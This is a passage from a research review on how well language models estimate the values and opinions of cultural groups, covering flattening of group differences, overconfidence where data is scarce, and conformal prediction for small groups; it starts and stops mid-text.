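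$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}$$

Their index is the model's η² minus the human one. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. The index can rise even if a model doesn't exaggerate the differences between group averages. If group membership explains 10% of the variation and a model halves the standard deviation within each group, the share rises to 31% even though the averages stay the same. A high index may therefore reflect false consensus within groups.

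It also includes sampling noise, because the model's figure is based on about 100 simulated people per question, while the human figure is based on the full survey. With seven political categories, chance alone would make politics seem to explain about 6% of the variation among 100 people. That is small compared with 67%, but the typical excess on the American questions was only 3–10 points, so noise could account for much of it.

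Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, compare whole distributions. For each question q, they average the countries' distributions and measure how far each country c lies from that average. They then divide the result for the model by the result for the survey:

$$CD = \frac{1}{|Q||C|}\sum_q\sum_c JSD(p_{c,q}\,\|\,\bar p_q), \qquad CDP = \frac{CD_{model}}{CD_{survey}}$$

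A score below 100% means flattening, and one above 100% means caricature. With prompts that gave only the country, four open models scored 184–501%. With detailed personas, they scored 14–59%, yet these personas usually did best on the ordinary measures of fit. The personas' traits came from a list that ignored the country, so some flattening was to be expected. But the ordinary measures barely detect flattening. Moving every country's real answers 20% of the way to the average removes 38% of the divergence, but adds an error only 0.5% as large as the typical model's error on the World Values Survey.

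In that experiment, shrinking all differences to 0.8 of their size left a score of 62%, close to 0.8², so the score behaves roughly like the square of the compression ratio used earlier. Scores of 14–59% correspond to ratios of about 0.4–0.8, and scores of 184–501% to about 1.4–2.2. Like the compression ratio, the score doesn't measure direction. Two countries could swap places without changing it, so it should be reported with a correlation.

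Models make their worst errors about attitudes and religion, which matter for estimating a group's values. Wang and colleagues found that their typical model reproduced 76% of the differences between groups in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. The statistical model reproduced 92% and 77%. On attitudes, the typical difference between religious groups vanished, and some differences were reversed. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to think that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven models showed atheists as more likely to think so. Hu and colleagues also found that models did worst on religion. The SimBench score fell by 9.9 points when people's religiosity was specified, compared with 1.2 when their gender was.

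### The values of a dominant culture

A model with no information about a group may give its default answers. In 2024 the concern was that training pushed these answers towards American opinion. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared small Llama 2 and Mistral models before and after the training that turned them into chatbots, using 245 survey questions asked in seven countries. The training brought the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Brazil, Germany or Australia. Those models are long obsolete, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

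Later work still finds a common default, though not always a purely American one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about the responses they preferred and gave the same prompts to 21 models. People's preferences varied widely, even within the United States, but all 21 models leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. The developer's nationality may matter less than expected, since *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, the ratings models gave for an unnamed society mostly resembled those they gave for the United States. But *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026), which compared metaphors for concepts such as time and death, found that the default was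 closer to the American version for only some concepts.

Leaving out the group's name reveals a model's default but doesn't prove that the model uses it for a group it knows little about. A more direct test would be to name many groups and check whether the model's estimates err towards the default, and more so for groups with less text.

### How training narrows the answers

Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. On questions where people largely agree, the tuned models scored up to 40 points higher on SimBench. The advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes/no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On questions that divide people more evenly, tuning made the predictions worse.

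In a statistical breakdown of the overall effect, tuning itself added 6.5 points, probably by improving understanding of the task, and narrower answers subtracted 1.7 points. But Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for the untuned models and written percentages for the tuned ones. Written percentages are usually more spread out, so the loss from narrowing may be larger than 1.7 points.

Hu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to what training rewards. A model trained to predict text does badly if it gives a low probability to anything people often write, so it has to cover the whole range of opinion. Training on human preferences instead rewards responses that people like, so when raters are divided, a model wins more approval by always giving the majority's favourite than by varying its answers to match the split.

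This explanation can't be complete, because the Llama model that Ziaei followed through its training lost half its spread in the first stage, before preference training, which restored a little of it. The first stage may narrow the spread because it teaches the model to imitate example responses, which usually show a single good response to each request. After the first stage, the ratio of the model's spread to people's was 0.81 in Western countries and 0.43 in the others, although the two ratios had started out level. A smaller Qwen model had almost no such gap, so training doesn't always produce one.

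Fine-tuning the model on World Values Survey answers made the narrowing worse. When Ziaei did this, the model's accuracy on individuals rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but its spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio was 0.70–0.87 in the five Western countries and only 0.11 in Nigeria. Giving less varied answers can raise accuracy, since always giving a country's most common answer would have been right 63.2% of the time, with no spread at all.

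Ziaei's ratio measures spread within countries, but differences between countries can also disappear from a model's answers. The fine-tuned model answered 1, "never", for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries when asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The real average in Kenya was 3.44 on the ten-point scale. GPT-4o, without this fine-tuning, also gave everyone the same answer.

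Attempts to restore the spread afterwards had limited success. Rewarding a smaller model for answers that many people had given reduced its ratio from about 0.7 to 0.21, because a model earns that reward most reliably by always giving the most popular answer. Taking 5% of the answers from a different model raised the ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 overall, and from 0.13 to 0.36 in Nigeria, but the added variety may not match real disagreement.

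### Why narrow answers look like knowledge

Suppose the clinic simulates 40 patients and all 40 prefer that the family hear first. If these were randomly chosen real patients, the clinic could conclude that at least 91% of all patients feel this way. But the model may have based all 40 answers on one guess about Tamil families, in which case simulating 400 patients would give the clinic no more evidence.

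The output doesn't show which of these the clinic has. On one survey question where nearly everyone agrees, all the models in Ziaei's study gave very narrow answers and were right for almost 90% of people. Their answers to the question about wife-beating were just as narrow, even though opinion in Kenya was widely divided. If narrowness were read as confidence, the models would look equally confident on both questions. The fine-tuned model would also look surer about Nigerians than about Australians, because its spread ratio was 0.11 for Nigeria and 0.79 for Australia.

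## Does a model's confidence fall when it knows less about a group?

A model's confidence probably falls when it knows less about a group, but by less than it should. We found no study that measures this directly for group values, so we base this answer on research on population statistics, cultural facts and languages with little text, and on a few small studies of opinion.

### What a direct test needs

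To test this directly, researchers would have a model estimate what share of people in each of many groups hold a particular view, and give a 95% interval for each estimate. They would need the true shares, from surveys, and a measure of how much training text deals with each group's views on the topic. The intervals should be wider for groups with less text, and 95% of them should still contain the true share.

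In the earlier example, groups vary around the average with a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppose a model's estimates are as good as its evidence allows, but it always gives an interval of 10 points either way.

| Effective sample size of the evidence | Correct 95% interval | Coverage of a fixed ±10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3 points | over 99% |
| 100 | ±9 points | 96% |
| 10 | ±21 points | 64% |
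| 0 | ±29 points | 50% |

Suppose a model's intervals widen from ±3 points for the best-known groups to ±10 points for the least-known ones, where their coverage is only 50%. The model would pass a test of whether confidence falls, even though it is underconfident about the best-known groups and badly overconfident about the least-known ones. A test therefore has to measure both interval width and coverage.

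The surveys also need enough respondents in every group. If only 50 people in a group answered, the survey figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the model's evidence about that group is worth ten answers, a correct 95% interval would then seem to have only 90% coverage. Low-data groups usually have the fewest respondents, so a test that ignores this error would find overconfidence about them even if there were none.

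Measuring how much training text there is for a group is harder. Researchers would have to count documents in an open model's public training data or use one of the imperfect stand-ins described earlier, such as internet access.

A first test could use the ratings from 90 societies in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. GPT-5's estimates correlate with people's ratings at 0.89 within the average Western society and 0.78 within the average African one. To see whether its confidence drops too, someone would have to run the prompts again and ask for an interval around each average rating.

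### Intervals around population figures

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about personality, health and work, such as what percentage of people in Germany are extremely conscientious. Each answer had to include an estimate and a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true figure only 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. If the errors follow a bell curve, intervals with 44% coverage are about 3.4 times too narrow, and those with 9% coverage are about 17 times too narrow.

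Larger models had higher coverage. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 9.5%. More reasoning made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but did not reliably improve coverage. Haiku also gave no usable estimate for about a quarter of the questions, and most such responses across the models were refusals or requests for clarification. A model can therefore decline many questions and still be far too sure of the answers it gives.

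The models were more accurate on familiar topics. Their estimates beat a fixed guess of 50% for 89% of the personality questions, but for only 61% of the questions from an American health survey. On the health questions, their median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. The study does not compare interval widths by how much text exists about each group, so it can't show whether the models were less confident when they knew less.

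Many of these questions ask for a percentage of a named population, as a question about group values would. The low coverage probably carries over to questions about values, but the exact figures may not. Governments publish a lot of health statistics, while hardly anyone publishes the opinions of low-data groups, so a model has less evidence about those opinions. On the other hand, some of the questions were about quantities such as salaries, where an estimate can be off by any amount. The error in estimating a percentage is limited because the answer must be between 0% and 100%.

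The confidence level requested in a prompt also seems to have little effect on how often models' intervals contain the right answer. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions with answers in powers of ten, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time when the prompt requested 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. These models were small and are now old, but the pattern is worth checking in current ones. If the requested level makes no difference, a 99% interval for a group's values might contain the correct value about two-thirds of the time.

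The same model's token probabilities gave much better intervals, with coverage of 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels, so they contained uncertainty that the written intervals left out. Token probabilities may not help with opinions, because on World Values Survey questions they were more concentrated than written percentages.

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model acts as if it could draw on only a slice of its own distribution of possible answers, in a different position each time. If the slice holds 65% of the distribution, the truth will lie outside it 35% of the time, however wide an interval the user requests. If the slice always holds the same share, a model's intervals will widen for unfamiliar groups, and coverage will be equally low for all groups. If the share is smaller for groups with less training data, coverage will be worst for those groups. FermiEval has no groups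 to compare, so it can't be used to determine which happens.

### Confidence about cultural facts

Overconfidence is also severe on questions about local culture. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,064 factual questions on subjects such as history, customs and idioms from local sources in eleven languages. When most of the models they checked stated confidence above 90%, they were right 20–50% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate of the 21 models in the study, had an expected calibration error of 39 points.

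These calibration results are for each model as a whole, not for each language. A model might be less confident about Malay customs than about English ones and still be overconfident about both. The eleven languages all have more text than most African languages, and they don't include Arabic, Hindi or Swahili.

Some models do avoid committing to an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a non-committal answer to 39% of the questions, compared with 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. It gave fewer wrong answers (22%, down from 34%) but also fewer right ones (40%, down from 48%). If Opus 4.7 would otherwise have answered much as Opus 4.6 did, about 41% of the extra answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 58.5% of the answers Opus 4.6 gave. Its choice of which answers to withhold would therefore be only slightly better than random.

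A model may be less overconfident about a group's values than about facts, since it can infer those values from similar groups. But developers can check facts and train a model to be less confident about the ones it gets wrong, whereas they have no answers to train on for the values of an unsurveyed group.

### Sixteen African languages

Grimbly's study of 16 African languages provides the most detailed evidence on models' confidence where text is scarce. Its main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option exam questions per language, which professionals translated from English. Grimbly compared how confident seven open models were in their answers with whether those answers were right.

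The models were half as accurate in the African languages as in English. Confidence based on token probability was also much worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.82 in English. The expected calibration error was 19 points higher. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence fell by about 19 points less than their accuracy did.

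Part of the gap in AUROC may arise because the questions are harder for the models in African languages. Suppose half of the questions are easy and a model gets 95% of them right, while the other half are so hard that it guesses and gets 25% right. It gives 95% confidence on every easy question and 25% on every hard one. Its AUROC over all the questions is 0.86, because most right answers are to easy questions and most wrong answers are to hard ones. On the hard questions alone, its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. AUROC can therefore change with the mix of easy and hard questions, even when the model assigns confidence in the same way.

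Grimbly therefore repeated the comparison with different sets of English questions. To judge difficulty, it used the error rates of either 5,226 other models or the other models in the test.

| English questions in the comparison | African AUROC minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All questions | −0.22 |
| Only the hardest, until English accuracy equals African accuracy | about +0.02 |
| All, with more weight on hard ones until accuracy is equal | −0.05 to 0.00 |
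| All, compared with African questions of equal English difficulty | −0.20 to −0.12 |

The second row uses difficulty scores from the other models in the test. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was 0.54, lower than the 0.60 across all the African questions. Lower accuracy alone does not explain the gap, which stayed the same when Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until accuracy was equal. The gap disappeared only when the remaining English questions were hard.

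The last row compares questions with translations that are equally hard in English, and 54–91% of the gap remains. But the models were less accurate in the African languages at almost every difficulty level. A question that is easy in English may be hard in Wolof if the model can barely read Wolof. Grimbly concludes that the remaining gap could come from a weaker confidence signal or from the questions being harder for the model in the African language, and recommends reporting both the raw and adjusted gaps.

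Comparing a model's confidence about Americans with its confidence about a low-data group would raise the same problem. If the low-data group's values are unusual, they are harder to estimate, so a lower AUROC for that group would not prove that the model's confidence is a worse guide to whether its estimates are right. Researchers could measure difficulty by how far an estimate pooled from other groups misses the true share, then compare estimates of equal difficulty.

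The raw result matters more to someone deciding whether to use a model. Grimbly calculated what share of questions each model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate exceeded its error rate in English. In the African languages, the share was 7.6% (95% interval 5.1–10.4%). This is somewhat optimistic, because Grimbly used the right answers to choose the cut-offs. If the models had been more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, the share would have been 50.8% with the same answers. Low accuracy and poor ranking therefore each account for about half of the shortfall from 100%. Rescaling the confidence reduced the calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the share almost unchanged at 7.5%, because it kept the answers in the same order.

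Confidence stated in words was less reliable. Its AUROC in the African languages was 0.54, close to chance, and its calibration error was 0.56. Larger models had a bigger accuracy gap between languages. Accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English between the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. All of these models are small by current standards, so newer ones may be more accurate in both English and the African languages.

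This is limited evidence about group values, because the questions cover school subjects and come from an American test. They measure how well a model works in Swahili, not what it knows about Swahili speakers. Machine-translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of the gap at equal difficulty, so part of the problem was reading the question. Researchers can avoid that problem by asking about Swahili speakers in English, but an assistant that talks to patients in their own language still faces it, and may also know little about their values.

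### Confidence about opinions

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested models' confidence when estimating people's opinions. Six models answered 60 GlobalOpinionQA questions as if they were people from twelve countries, including the United States, Kenya and Pakistan. Their combined estimates of the share of people who chose an option were off by about 20 percentage points on average. Zerhoudi then tested whether anything in the models' answers could identify estimates off by more than 10 points.

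Variation in a single model's repeated answers was almost useless for this. On estimates of the difference between two countries, its AUROC was 0.51–0.58 for five of the six models, where 0.5 is chance. This supports the earlier warning about agreement among repeated answers. Disagreement between the models was a better signal, with an AUROC of 0.75–0.80 on the same estimates.

Disagreement between models also misses errors that all the models share. If every model estimates that 20% of a country agrees and the real figure is 60%, the models don't disagree at all. Of the variance in the errors, 58% was common to all six models. About two-thirds of this shared error was the same in every country, so it cancels out when one country's figure is subtracted from another's. Disagreement therefore identified errors in the combined estimates better for differences between countries (0.87) than for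 single countries (0.71).

Zerhoudi chose twelve of the countries with the most survey data, and even for these, a single model's consistency reveals little about its errors. The study therefore can't show whether the signal gets worse for groups with little data, but it plausibly does. Models that have read little about a group are likely to fall back on similar defaults and stereotypes, so they could agree more with each other while being further from the truth.

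Values are often implicit in what people say, and models' answers may not reflect where the evidence is ambiguous. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) had six experts and four open models identify the three main values in each of twelve long interviews with people in China. The experts often disagreed. Two of the models, Llama and Qwen, varied less across prompts than the experts varied from one another. The models' answers also varied on somewhat different values from those that divided the experts, with correlations of at most 0.46. Twelve interviews is a very small sample, and because the models were given the transcripts, the study tests interpretation more than knowledge about a group.

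*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) gave a values questionnaire directly to JEV, a commercial model that gives a probability for each answer option and does not write text. JEV answered as Saudi and American respondents, in English and in Arabic. When asked in the way its developer recommends, it was less confident in Arabic, which seems appropriate for a model trained mainly on English. But the difference between its Saudi and American answers was about equally far from a published benchmark in both languages, so lower confidence did not go with a larger error on this measure. The benchmark is a rough check because it comes from older surveys of other people. JEV's confidence is also calculated from how its probabilities are spread over the options, so low confidence may reflect expected disagreement among respondents as much as lack of knowledge.

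### Familiar names and unfamiliar views

The trivia study by Kandpal and colleagues suggested that even plenty of text about a group may not include its views on a particular question. If a model's confidence depends on how familiar the group's name is, it will be too high when the group is well known but few people have written about its views on that question.

Such a signal could still pass the usual tests. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. One simulated confidence method ignored the answers and reported only how likely an average answer to that question was to be right. It still scored well, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. The paper also tested ten real methods on eleven models and found that most hardly changed their confidence when the meaning of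 the answer changed. A method like that could give the clinic 80% confidence both that most patients want to be told and that most do not.

A model whose confidence depended only on the group and the question would still be doing much of what it should if it were less confident about every unfamiliar group. But a model's confidence may depend on something else, such as the language. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models rated how hard texts were to read. Llama 70B was more accurate on French encyclopedia articles than on English ones (95% compared with 89%), but it stated higher confidence on the English ones. The models did poorly on Greek textbooks, yet their confidence was rarely below 7 on a scale from 1 to 9. So confidence was lower outside English, but not reliably lower where the models made more mistakes.

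Research on what happens inside models suggests how a confident answer about one group can rest on another group's data. *CulTrace* (2025) tracked which culture small models seemed to be processing at each layer as they answered cultural questions. For most cultures, a wider region came first, such as North Africa in questions about Algeria. Each model also had a default culture that appeared by mistake in questions about any culture. The default was Japan in one Llama model and the United States in one Gemma model. Starting from the region is sensible, as in partial pooling, but if a model has nothing to add about Algeria, its answer should be as uncertain as an estimate for an unknown North African country. The text of the answer may not show that it rests on another group's data.

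None of these studies tests the role of a group's name directly. A simple experiment would ask a model about a famous group's views on a topic people often write about, the same group's views on a topic people rarely write about, and the views of a group with an invented name. If confidence comes from the name, it should be about equally high for both topics and low only for the invented group. If it comes from knowledge of the group's views, it should also be low for the rarely discussed topic.

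### How training can raise confidence

Part of the problem may come from instruction tuning, the training that turns a model into an assistant. Grimbly cites a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues which found that this tuning raised models' confidence in many languages with little or no gain in accuracy. This happened even in languages with little text that were absent from the tuning data. If the same is true of groups, a model could become more confident about people who did not appear in its tuning data. Ziaei's finding that answers narrowed most outside Western countries would fit this, though narrow answers are not the same as high confidence.

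The way developers grade models can also encourage guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If the test took away half a point for a wrong answer, guessing would lose 0.05 points on average, and "I don't know" would score better.

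Even a score that penalizes mistakes can favour the model that answers more questions. The main score in MSQA combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that are correct. Claude Opus 4.7 made about a third fewer mistakes than Claude Opus 4.6 but scored lower (49.0 compared with 52.8) because it declined so many questions. The more cautious Opus 4.7 may well be better for a clinic that would do harm by acting on a wrong answer, but a developer who chose by this score would pick Opus 4.6.

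These incentives apply to facts, and nobody seems to have tested how much they affect estimates of group values. They probably do affect them, since a model that habitually gives definite answers would also give them to questions that have no definite answer. Developers could reduce the incentive by asking models for intervals and scoring them, with a penalty for width and a larger penalty for missing the true value. To do this for groups with little training data, where it matters most, they would need survey answers from those groups.

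### Do people notice when a model is too sure?

Overconfidence would do less harm if users discounted it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether people do this, with bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions and the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", but not the answer. They chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. When the wording was confident, they relied on the model about 65% of the time.

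The researchers also measured how often strongly worded answers were wrong. They used translated exam questions and prompted the models to say how sure they were. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often someone who sees a strongly worded answer would rely on it and be misled. For GPT-4o, the results were:

| Language | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | How often people relied on strong wording | Both |
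|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 66% | 7% |
| French | 16% | 55% | 9% |
| German | 15% | 62% | 10% |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% | 12% |

GPT-4o is an old model, and current models probably make fewer errors on such questions. People's responses to wording are less likely to have changed. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, and most of its expressions of confidence in Japanese were weak. But participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, so the extra hedging did not protect them. A phrase that makes an English speaker cautious may not have the same effect in translation.

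Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain answers, which contain no expression of confidence, even more than on strongly worded ones. Models rarely express confidence unless prompted to, so most answers users see are plain. Many readers would therefore trust a sentence such as "families in this region prefer to hear the diagnosis first", although it might rest on a few remarks by outsiders.

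A confident error about a group's values may be more dangerous than one about geography because it is harder to check. Anyone can look up the capital of Kiribati, but a nurse has nowhere to look up what patients in one district prefer. Members of the group could correct the model from their own experience, but the people who rely on such estimates are often outsiders. There is also almost no evidence on how speakers of languages with little text interpret a model's hedges. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) collects people's interpretations in seven languages, including Hindi and Italian, but all seven are widely written. Before relying on phrases like "probably" or "I'm not sure", the clinic would have to test how its own Tamil-speaking patients and staff understand them.

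## Can statistical correction make the confidence right for a small group?

Models are usually too sure of their estimates, so one remedy is to ignore their stated confidence and measure how far off they have been in the past. If a model's estimates missed by up to 20 points on groups with good surveys, we can put 20 points on either side of its next estimate. Statisticians can prove how often such ranges will contain the true value, but only on average over many cases. For a small group, the ranges can contain it much less often.

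### Building intervals from past errors

The standard method is conformal prediction. Take a survey question about whether the effect of AI will be very positive, somewhat positive, neither, somewhat negative or very negative. A predictor, which could be a language model or an ordinary regression, gives each respondent a probability for each of the five answers. Split conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of answers that should contain the person's real answer 90% of the time:

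1. Set aside some respondents whose answers we know and on whom the predictor did not train, say 99 of them. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one an error score, such as one minus the probability that the predictor gave to the person's real answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.88.
4. For a new respondent, keep every answer with a score of 0.88 or less, which means a probability of at least 12%. If the predictor gives the five answers 10%, 35%, 30%, 20% and 5%, the set contains the three in the middle.

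The proof is short. Add the new respondent's score to the other 99. If nothing distinguishes the new respondent from the calibration cases, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The real answer is in the set whenever the rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90% of the time. With n calibration cases and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the score with rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and

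$$P(\text{the set contains the real answer}) \ge \frac{\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

This holds for any predictor, however bad. A poor one gets larger sets, not lower coverage.

The method needs the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from one population meet this condition. The condition fails if the calibration cases are Americans and the new case is a patient in northern Sri Lanka. It can also fail when people come in clusters, such as students from many classrooms, where those in the same room may resemble one another (*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, 2023).

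These sets predict one person's answer, so their size mostly reflects the spread of opinion. To get an interval for a group's share, we have to treat whole groups as the cases. With surveys from 66 countries, we could measure how far the model's estimate was from each survey result. The 90% interval for a new country would then be the model's estimate plus or minus the 61st smallest of those errors. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine surveyed groups, and a 95% interval needs at least 19, however many people answered in each. The new group must also be exchangeable with the surveyed ones, as if a lottery had decided which groups got a survey, but in practice that depends on money, access and interest.

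### Twelve groups in an American survey

As the first section showed, overall coverage can be 90% even if an estimator is wrong about every low-data group. An exact guarantee for every kind of case would prevent this, but *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that finite data cannot provide one without strong assumptions. A common compromise is to choose the groups in advance and set a separate threshold for each, using only that group's calibration cases.

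In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested this on the AI question above, which the Pew Research Center asked an American panel in August 2024. They sorted 4,591 respondents into 12 groups by race or ethnicity and education, and randomly divided the respondents into training, calibration and test sets 100 times. The predictors were statistical models, not language models. The strongest, a decision-tree method called XGBoost, used 66 other pieces of information about each person.

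With one threshold for everyone, overall coverage was 90–91% for all four predictors. But the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups in a single split averaged 13 to 15 points. For XGBoost, separate thresholds made this gap slightly wider:

| Threshold (XGBoost) | Overall coverage | Average gap within a split | Gap between groups' averages over all splits | Average answers per set |
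|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 90.5% | 13.5 points | 5.6 points | 3.24 |
| One per group | 90.8% | 14.7 points | 3.8 points | 3.28 |
| One per group, moved towards the common one | 90.6% | 13.3 points | 3.4 points | 3.25 |

The two gap columns differ because much of the gap in any one split is due to chance. The smallest groups had about 30 to 45 people in each test set. Even if every group's real coverage were 90%, test groups of these sizes would produce an average gap of more than 10 points. Averaging over the splits removes much of this noise. With a common threshold, the averages ran from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for people in the "Asian/Other" category with some college education. Even this difference is uncertain, because the first figure comes from 151 people and could have a standard error of nearly 3 points. So the study shows that we can't infer much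 about individual groups from good overall coverage, but it doesn't show that these particular groups would be badly covered in a new sample.

Separate thresholds brought the groups' long-run average coverage closer together, raising it to 92.5% for Black college graduates. But the small groups' thresholds now depended on few people. The smallest group had 32 calibration cases and Black college graduates had 45, compared with 355 in the largest group. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, explain that the promised 90% is an average over all the calibration samples one might have drawn. With 32 cases, actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 5 points and falls below 85% about one time in eight. With 355 cases, the standard deviation is 1.6 points. A pollster has only one calibration sample,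 so a threshold that is right on average may be wrong for the group being polled.

With 32 cases, using the largest score as the threshold reduces the chance that real coverage is below 90% to about 3%. But this also makes the sets larger, and the largest score in a small sample is often very large.

Rafe and Das instead moved each group's threshold towards the common one:

$$\text{threshold used} = w \times \text{group threshold} + (1-w) \times \text{common threshold}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+50}$$

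This is the partial pooling weight, applied to a threshold instead of a group's mean. A group's own threshold gets a weight of 0.39 if the group has 32 calibration cases, and 0.88 if it has 355. The pooled thresholds undid the harm, but the gap within a split was only 0.2 points narrower than with one threshold for everyone. For Black college graduates, separate thresholds had added 0.44 answers to the average set, and pooling cut that increase to 0.16. The researchers chose the constant 50 to suit their smallest groups, whereas a full partial pooling calculation would estimate it from how much the groups really differ.

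A pooled threshold also loses the formal guarantee, because it no longer corresponds to a rank among the calibration scores. Pooling only the prediction keeps the guarantee and may give smaller sets. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018), the prediction for a person uses other people's data, and ordinary conformal prediction then sets the width from that person's own data.

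Two other results from the Pew data suggest caution about general rules. Separate thresholds narrowed the gap from 13.8 to 10.9 points for a predictor that used no information about the respondents and always gave the overall shares. Rafe and Das think that separate thresholds do harm when a predictor's pattern of confidence differs between groups and the groups are small. When they set the thresholds using the survey's population weights, XGBoost's gap widened to 17.7 points. These weights correct the sample's make-up by counting some people several times as much as others, which makes a threshold based on 32 people even less stable.

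The same shortage of cases affects language models. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) uses conformal methods to filter false claims out of models' answers. The thresholds were unstable for small groups. Merging similar groups made the results steadier but removed the strict guarantee for each group.

### A new group with a few answers

Hierarchical conformal prediction is designed to give intervals for people from a group missing from the calibration data. It gives every surveyed group the same total weight, however many of its members answered. The new group gets the same weight, and the method treats its unknown errors as infinitely large. With ten surveyed groups, the new group's weight is 1/11, or about 9%. A 95% interval allows only 5% of errors to fall outside it, so the interval has to be infinitely wide. That width is appropriate, because ten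 groups are too few to establish what would happen in 95% of groups.

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to use a few answers from the new group. The method uses half of them to move the prediction towards the group's own average and the other half to help set the threshold. Because the new group's sample is unfinished, the method also assigns it a final size, copied from a randomly chosen surveyed group.

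They tested this on the incomes of full-time workers aged 25 to 54 who had moved to the United States in 2000 or later. In each of 1,000 trials, they predicted the income of one worker in one Californian area, using 20 other areas for reference.

| Answers from the new area | Average width of a 90% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (earlier method) | $531,000 | 98% |
| 5 | $316,000 | 97% |
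| 10 | $248,000 | 96% |
| 20 | $175,000 | 94% |

Using five local answers narrowed the intervals by about 40%, and using 20 narrowed them by two thirds. Part of the narrowing came from removing excess caution, since the widest intervals covered 98% of incomes when 90% would have been enough. Data from the other areas still helped when there were 20 local answers, because intervals built from those 20 alone were wider, at $211,000 on average.

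The guarantee again requires the groups to be exchangeable, and it requires the number of people sampled from a group to be unrelated to how its members answer. As with partial pooling, this is doubtful for low-data groups. Mallick and colleagues found in simulations that moderate violations do not always do much harm, but the guarantee no longer applies when these conditions are violated. Even when it applies, it holds only on average across groups, so coverage can be low in unusual groups if it is high in ordinary ones.

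### How many people is a model worth?

A researcher can easily generate thousands of simulated answers, and the usual formula for a margin of error then gives a very narrow interval around the wrong number. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) illustrates this with a true mean of 0.4 and a simulated mean of 0.6, as if 40% of people would say yes to a question but 60% of simulated people did. With 10,000 simulated answers, the 95% interval is about 59–61%. With 100, it is about 50–70%, which still excludes the true figure of 40%. With 20, it is about 39–81%, which just includes it. In the simulated run that the paper plots, the interval is too wide to be useful up to about six answers and excludes the true mean from about 18 onwards.

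The method therefore limits the number of simulated answers, so that the interval becomes wide enough to allow for the model's bias. The right number depends on how biased the model is, which a researcher can learn from questions that people have already answered. For each of these questions, the researcher builds intervals from one simulated answer, two, three and so on, and checks whether they contain the average human answer. Write G(i) for the share of questions on which the interval from i simulated answers misses. The chosen number is

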